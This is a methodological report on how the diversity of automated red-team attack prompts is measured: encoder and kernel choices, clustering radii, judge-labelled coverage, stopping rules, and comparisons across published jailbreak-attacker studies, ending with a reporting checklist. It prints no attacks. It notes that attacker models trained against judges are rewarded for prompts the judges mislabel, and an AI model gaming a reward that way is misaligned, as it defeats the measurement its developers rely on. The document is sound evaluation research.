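All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 missed it at round 8 only because the top of its interval was 0.754.

The intervals show how much the results might change with a different selection of behaviours from the same public list. They do not include the variation that could come from training the attacker again or from having the same attacker write eight new attacks per behaviour. At round 12 the three runs differed by only about 0.02, but they used the same behaviours, so their agreement is not evidence that the results would hold for other behaviours. Tava had set aside 208 behaviours from the same list and 172 from a second one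 for final tests, but did not score them.

Tava calls the intervals nominal, meaning that the 95% level is not adjusted for how the experiment ended or for the three checks in each run. The experiment stopped after round 12 partly because of budget, but the decision came after measurements at the 22nd of 24 attacker updates had put the whole interval below 0.75 in every run. Retention fluctuates during training. In run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18, a change about as large as a typical interval is wide. Stopping when the values are low makes it more likely that they reflect a chance dip.

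The attackers wrote new attacks for the final check after this decision, which helps a little, but between 47% and 74% of the texts were identical to ones from the previous measurement, and the attackers and behaviours were the same. The final intervals are 0.05 to 0.07 below the threshold, and a modest allowance for stopping could use up part of that margin. It would not change the finding that diversity fell, since the intervals are far below 1.

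A loss of more than a quarter is less certain after accounting for attack length. Tava added a comparison between attacks of similar length after the original design, and in it the final retentions were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The upper ends of their intervals were 0.843, 0.751 and 0.800, all above 0.75, so none of the three runs would have met the criterion in this comparison.

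## Encoders, settings and the diversity figures in published papers

The intervals in the last section assume a fixed encoder and settings. Changing the encoder can move a score much further than drawing a new sample of prompts, and rarefaction does not correct for this. Drawing 50 prompts from a set of 500 only selects which rows and columns of the similarity matrix go into the score. The entries come from the encoder and are the same in every draw. Two teams that rarefy the same 500 prompts to 50 with different encoders will therefore get different averages, however many subsets they draw.

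### How encoders differ

Encoders often give different cosine similarities to the same pair of unrelated prompts. One may give 0.1 and another 0.6, because their developers trained them on different data and for different purposes. The table shows how this affects the diversity score of 50 prompts when every pair has the same similarity.

| Similarity of each pair | Average cosine distance | Vendi score of 50 prompts |
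|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

All four rows could describe the same prompts. For a few hundred red-team prompts, the typical similarity between prompts usually affects the Vendi score much more than the upper limit set by the number of embedding dimensions.

Text length also affects embeddings. Many encoders build an embedding by averaging one vector per word. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a part that all words share and a random part with ten times the squared length. Averaging over more words cancels more of the random parts, so two unrelated texts of 10 words have a similarity of about 0.50, two of 40 words about 0.80 and two of 80 words about 0.89. Real encoders are more complicated, but longer attacks from Tava's untrained attackers also tended to be closer together. Some encoders also truncate long texts.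 The widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ignores everything after 256 tokens by default, so two attacks that share a long opening and differ only at the end can get identical embeddings.

Tava's attacks grew longer during training, while Zhao and colleagues found that theirs became shorter. Their method, DiveR-CT, also wrote slightly longer prompts than curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT), an earlier method that rewards novelty as well as success. They therefore added two measures that they describe as insensitive to length. One of them, distinct-k, is normally the share of k-word sequences that are distinct. In the runs where both methods succeeded on about 69% of attempts, DiveR-CT and CRT scored 0.343 and 0.342 for two-word sequences. For three-word sequences CRT was slightly ahead, 0.673 to 0.648. The two methods are about level in this group, although Zhao and colleagues write that DiveR-CT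 wins consistently on these measures. A Vendi score based on word sequences had put DiveR-CT far ahead, 0.964 to 0.559. Length may not explain why the results differ, because the measures also differ in other ways.

An encoder can also miss a difference that matters. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, warn against using semantic embeddings to tell human writing from simulated writing. They argue, without testing the claim, that such embeddings capture what a text asserts and typically ignore the emotional and cultural side of how someone says it. If they are right, this affects red-teaming, because an emotional appeal and a blunt request for the same thing are different attacks.

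### Kernels, bandwidths and cluster radii

Even with the same embeddings, the choice of kernel can change the score by a factor of ten. One example is a set of 50 prompts with embeddings of length 1, where every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7.

| Kernel | Kernel value for each pair | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.70 | 5.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.74 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.6 | 0.43 | 17.2 |
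| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 0.04 | 49.0 |

A bandwidth is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. Ospanov and Farnia used σ = 30 for photographs and 0.6 for text, and both are sensible because the encoders produce vectors of very different lengths. Even with vectors of length 1, σ = 0.6 separates unrelated texts clearly under an encoder that gives them a similarity of 0.1, but much less clearly under one that gives them 0.7.

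The same applies to the radius in DBSCAN. A cosine radius of 0.3 links prompts with a similarity of at least 0.7, so an encoder that gives all pairs at least 0.75 puts every prompt into one cluster. If another encoder gives even rewordings of the same attack only 0.65, no prompt has a neighbour, and the count is either the number of prompts or zero, depending on the minimum number of points. In Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues found that one of their attackers stayed ahead of another when they changed the radius. This is partial evidence that the ranking would hold under a new encoder, because changing the encoder is like changing the radius by a different amount for each pair.

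The choice of measure affects the size of the gap between methods even when it doesn't change their ranking. In the group just mentioned, DiveR-CT leads CRT on all four of Zhao and colleagues' main measures, by 4% on reversed Self-BLEU, 8% on average cosine distance, 46% on the embedding-based Vendi score and 72% on the word-based Vendi score.

### One comparison under five encoders

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* directly tests the effect of changing the encoder, though on research ideas rather than attacks. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model write drafts, read each other's and revise their own, and the model then picks one. The paper compares standard debate with simpler methods and with a new version, Creative-MAD, which gives each copy a different style of thinking and shows it only the two drafts least like its own.

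The small open model Qwen3-8B produced ideas for 300 scientific keywords. For each keyword and method, the researchers computed the Vendi score of five independent answers, so 5 is the highest possible score. They repeated this with five encoders.

| Method | MiniLM-L6 | Jina-v3 | Qwen3-Embedding | BGE-base | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 2.54 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
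| Revising its own answer | 2.59 | 2.29 | 2.44 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| Best of five drafts | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.94 |
| Standard debate | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.36 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| Debate with personas | 2.61 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.69 | 1.96 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 1.86 | 2.36 |
| Rank correlation with MiniLM-L6 | | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Every set has five answers, so neither set size nor the length of the embeddings can explain why the same single answers score 2.54 with one encoder and 1.66 with another. If all pairs within a set were equally similar, those scores would correspond to similarities of about 0.68 and 0.86. Comparing figures across papers could easily mislead a reader, because Creative-MAD, the most varied method under every encoder, scores lower with BGE-base (1.86) than the least varied method does with MiniLM-L6.

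The order of the methods changes much less between encoders than the scores do. The last row gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two encoders rank the methods identically. It averages 0.93. Part of this agreement comes from Creative-MAD, which ranks first by a wide margin with every encoder. Without it, the average falls to 0.88 and the figure for Qwen3-Embedding falls to 0.70. With all six methods included, the lowest correlation between any two of the five encoders is 0.77.

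The size of the gap between methods is less stable across encoders. Creative-MAD's lead over standard debate is 25% with EmbeddingGemma and 14% with BGE-base. The paper argues that standard debate makes answers less varied than single answers. Standard debate does score 1% to 3% lower with four encoders, but it scores 1% higher with Qwen3-Embedding. Gaps this small are uncertain even with one encoder, because the scores have standard deviations of about 0.05 with MiniLM-L6. The score of 2.61 for debate with personas also appears as 2.58 in the paper's main results, which is enough to move the method from second place to third or fourth. The evidence that debate reduces variety is stronger for another model, Gemma-3-12B, where the score falls from 2.69 to 2.44, but only with MiniLM-L6.

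Two encoders can disagree about which attacker's prompts are more varied, even if they agree on which of any two pairs of prompts is more alike. Suppose all of one attacker's prompts have similarity 0.5 to each other. A second attacker writes two kinds of prompt equally often, with similarity 0.95 within a kind and 0.15 between kinds. In large sets, their average distances are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first attacker appears more varied. If another encoder gives the square root of every similarity, the distances become 0.29 and 0.32, and the second attacker appears more varied. If the new distances were instead a fixed multiple of the old ones, the order of the attackers and the ratio between their averages would always stay the same. Real encoders fall somewhere between these two cases, which fits a result where large gaps between attackers survive a change of encoder and small ones do not.

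Agreement between encoders also does not show that they measure what people mean by variety. The researchers tested this by showing people the five answers from standard debate beside the five from Creative-MAD. People judged the Creative-MAD answers more varied for 35 of 40 queries, and the Vendi score was higher for those answers on 38. This supports the finding that Creative-MAD's answers are more varied overall. People and the score agreed on 88% of queries, but they would agree on about 84% by chance because both favored Creative-MAD so often. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the score can identify the more varied set for a particular query.

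### Judges in place of an encoder

Wang and colleagues avoid encoders because prompts far apart in an embedding are not necessarily different attacks, and because a distance threshold is hard to choose. In their method, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, judge models classify each prompt into one of 14 risk categories and one of 11 attack styles, and coverage is based on the resulting grid.

The labels have a clear meaning, but they depend on the judge, much as distances depend on the encoder. In their first setting, Wang and colleagues use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the style judge and give it only the names of the styles. In the second, they use GPT-4.1 and give it a description of each style along with the names. The starting data and target models also differ between the settings, so a difference in coverage has several possible causes.

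Labelling errors also fill cells. Suppose an attacker writes only one style of attack within one risk category, and the judge mislabels 2% of its prompts, spread evenly over the other ten styles. On average, about 1.8 of those ten cells would contain a mislabelled prompt after 100 prompts, and 8.6 would after 1,000. Coverage would more than triple, from 2.8 cells to 9.6, although the attacker used only one style. Counting a cell only when it holds several prompts would reduce the problem, as would checking a sample of each cell by hand.

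Coverage as Wang and colleagues define it has no minimum toxicity either, so a prompt that failed to draw a harmful reply can fill a cell. They also report a QD-Score, which adds up the highest toxicity in each cell. A QD-Score of 77 could mean 77 cells with a toxicity of 1 or all 154 cells with a toxicity of 0.5, so readers need both figures. The toxicity and style judges supply both the attackers' reward and the labels, so training rewards the attackers for prompts that the judges mislabel in their favour. The same problem arises when an attacker trains on embedding distance and researchers measure variety with the same encoder.

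### What published studies score

The table compares six red-teaming studies with the study of debate. DiveR-CT first appeared in 2024 and is the oldest.

| Study | Diversity measure | What decides similarity | Number scored | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, DiveR-CT | Self-BLEU, average distance, two Vendi scores | Word sequences, and a sentence encoder named in the appendix | 1,000 for the Vendi scores | Successes, pooled over a training run |
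| Wang and colleagues, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Coverage, QD-Score | Judge models | At most one prompt for each of 154 cells | Most toxic prompt in each cell, successful or not |
| *PersonaTeaming* | Word overlap, plus an embedding distance in the 2025 version | Single words, and an encoder for the distance | 2,000 per condition in the 2025 version, with 160 to 560 successes | All rewritten prompts for word overlap, successes for the distance |
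| Hu and colleagues, Jailbreak-Zero | DBSCAN clusters | Embeddings with radius 0.3, distance measure and minimum points not stated | Up to 1,000 per risk category | Successes, without near-duplicates |
| He and colleagues, ASPIRE | Gini-Simpson index, entropy | Labels for method and consequence | Up to 96 | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Tava | Average distance within a behaviour | Embeddings | Eight per behaviour, about 200 in all | Successful or not |
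| *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* | Vendi score, reversed Self-BLEU | MiniLM-L6, with four other encoders as a check | Five per query | All answers |

No two rows match in every column. Researchers who generate several texts for each input can most easily keep the set size constant. Kang and colleagues, for example, score eight continuations of each conversation and average over conversations, so every model is scored on sets of eight.

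The published spreads are also hard to compare, because papers use different measures. Zhao and colleagues give the standard error over three training runs, and Wang and colleagues the standard deviation over five. The debate study uses the standard deviation over three groups of answers, and Tava uses a 95% bootstrap interval over 25 behaviours. Multiplying a standard error from three runs by 1.7 gives the standard deviation, and multiplying it by 4.3 gives the margin of a 95% interval. DiveR-CT's Vendi score of 0.123 has a standard error of 0.012, so its interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.17. CRT's score in the same group, 0.084, lies inside that interval. DiveR-CT also leads in the two other groups, which have higher and lower success rates, so chance is a less likely explanation for its lead than any one group suggests.

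### Two comparisons worked through

Like Tava, Zhao and colleagues trained attackers purely for success and measured average cosine distance. Zhao and colleagues found 0.031 and Tava found about 0.14, so Tava's attackers seem to have kept more than four times as much variety.

If both teams had released their prompts, a third researcher could embed them with one encoder, leave out self-pairs, match the lengths and draw subsets of equal size. Zhao and colleagues scored only successes, while Tava included failures, so the researcher could also apply one inclusion rule to both sets. Applying that rule would require the targets' replies, or access to the same targets, so that a single judge could mark every attempt.

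The tasks would still differ. Tava gave the attacker a behaviour to elicit and measured distance among the eight attacks on that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and let it write a fourth, so the attacker chose its own subject and there are no assigned behaviours within which to average. Pooling Tava's attacks instead would mostly measure how much the behaviours differ from one another. With 25 behaviours, a distance of 0.14 within each and, for illustration, 0.6 between them, the pooled average would be 0.58. It would still round to 0.58 if the attacks within each behaviour were identical.

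The comparison still has some value. A pooled distance of 0.031 means that Zhao and colleagues' attacker wrote almost the same prompt each time, and their examples show it repeating one short question. Most other encoders would lead to the same conclusion, but they would not give the same factor of four.

The second pair appears better matched, since both teams scored 1,000 successful prompts at a time. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of training data, the best fine-tuned attacker produced 346 clusters per risk category. Zhao and colleagues report a Vendi score of 0.123 for DiveR-CT. The ordinary Vendi score cannot fall below 1, so they must have rescaled it. If they divided by 1,000, the set was as varied as 123 completely different prompts.

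Much of the gap between 346 and 123 could come from the order of the score. A cluster count is a Hill number of order 0, and this Vendi score has order 1. At 1,000 prompts, the invented attacker B has 43.7 types at order 0 and 10.2 at order 1, a ratio of more than four, compared with 2.8 for the published pair. Hu and colleagues also removed near-duplicates first, which raises the count, but each set they scored covers only one risk category, which should lower it.

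If the prompts were released, anyone could compute both scores on both sets, which would remove the differences in order, encoder and radius. Removing the difference in near-duplicate filtering would require either Hu and colleagues' unfiltered prompts or the same filter applied to DiveR-CT's. Nobody could remove the effect of the judge, because it shaped the attackers during training. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their toxicity classifier with Llama-Guard-2, which recognises more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT began to write cybersecurity attacks, which it had not done in the main experiments. The released prompts would not include those it would have written under Hu and colleagues' judge, and sorting its existing prompts into 14 categories would probably leave many categories with far fewer than 1,000 prompts.

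### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026, argues that readers often cannot compare attack success rates from different sources. To be comparable, two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. The earlier example, which compared one try with the best of 392, fails the first condition. A judge that flags harmless replies as harmful undermines the second.

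Both conditions apply to diversity scores. The first rules out comparing distances within a behaviour with distances across all prompts, or a score for all attempts with a score for successful ones. Encoders and labelling judges fail the second if they miss the differences a developer cares about. Keeping the best of many tries can also reduce diversity, because a judge that prefers one wording will repeatedly select it from a varied set of attempts.

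Diversity scores are harder to compare than success rates. A fixed attacker has the same expected success rate over 100 attempts as over 10,000, provided "attempt" means the same thing in both cases, but most diversity scores must also be compared at the same set size or coverage.

Judging errors are also easier to correct in a success rate than in a type count. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, and marks 22% of attempts as successes. The true rate is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. In 500 attempts there would be 90 true successes and 20 false ones. If the 90 came from attacker A's ten types and the 20 false successes were all of new and different types, the type count would be 30 instead of 10. The two error rates are enough to correct the success rate, but someone has to read the false successes to find out how many types they belong to.

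### Rescoring, reference sets and released prompts

The most reliable way to compare attackers is for one researcher to collect all their prompts and score them in a single pipeline, with the same filters, encoder, kernel, set size and subsets. This takes little compute compared with training an attacker. It removes differences between pipelines, but all the scores then depend on one encoder, whose weaknesses may favour one attacker. Repeating the calculation with two or three encoders from different developers shows which rankings depend on the choice of encoder. At least one of them should be an encoder that no attacker used in its reward.

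Researchers who cannot obtain other teams' prompts can score a public reference set beside their own, at the same size, and publish both figures. In the five-encoder test, for example, Creative-MAD's score ranges from 1.86 to 3.04, a factor of 1.64. With single answers as the reference set, the ratio of the two scores ranges from 1.12 to 1.24, a factor of only 1.10. This ratio is accurate enough to confirm a large difference, but not to rank methods that differ by 3%.

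The reference in this example is unusually good because the texts answered the same questions and came from the same model. A reference set of short questions would be a poor guide to attacks several paragraphs long. Researchers would also have to agree on which set to use. Zhao and colleagues instead used a public dataset of harmful requests, PKU-SafeRLHF, to measure how closely each attacker's wording resembled it. DiveR-CT's wording was closer to the dataset than CRT's at every level of success. Resemblance to a known dataset is a useful check on realism, but this measure gives a lower score to an attacker that finds something new.

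Releasing the prompts lets other researchers rescore them in any way. But successful attacks are harmful material, so a team may reasonably share them only with researchers who ask, or not at all. Such a team can still help by releasing less sensitive material.

| Released material | Can readers change the set size? | Can they change the kernel or radius? | Can they change the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
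| One score | No | No | No |
| Number of prompts of each type | Yes, for Hill numbers | No | No |
| Matrix of cosine similarities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embeddings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers can change the selection only if the file includes the failed attempts as well as the prompts and records, for each one, the judge's verdict, the target behaviour, the training run and the step at which the attacker wrote it.

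### What a paper should report

A paper that reports a diversity score for red-team prompts should give at least the following:

1. The source of the prompts, including whether the attacker was fixed or still learning, and the judge and threshold that defined a success.
2. The numbers of attempts, successes and prompts scored, with the number that each filter removed.
3. Whether the score pools all prompts or averages over behaviours, and how many prompts each behaviour contributes.
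4. The formula, including the order of a Hill number or Vendi score, the treatment of self-pairs, the references used for Self-BLEU and any division by the number of prompts.
5. The exact encoder and version, any task setting or instruction given to it, the length at which it cuts texts off, and whether the embeddings have length 1. Jina-v3, for instance, has separate settings for different tasks, so its name alone does not determine the embeddings.
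6. The kernel and bandwidth, or the clustering algorithm with its radius, distance measure, minimum number of points and treatment of noise. For labels, the judge model and its instructions.
7. The average length of each attacker's prompts.
8. The score at two or more common set sizes, with an interval and the unit that the researchers resampled.
9. The ranking under a second encoder, and the score of a public reference set in the same pipeline.

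Items 1 to 7 need only a paragraph or an appendix table, since the researchers already have the information. Items 8 and 9 need some extra computation but no new attacks. If space is short, the number of prompts scored, the selection rule and the encoder should come first, because without them a reader cannot tell whether two published scores describe the same kind of set.
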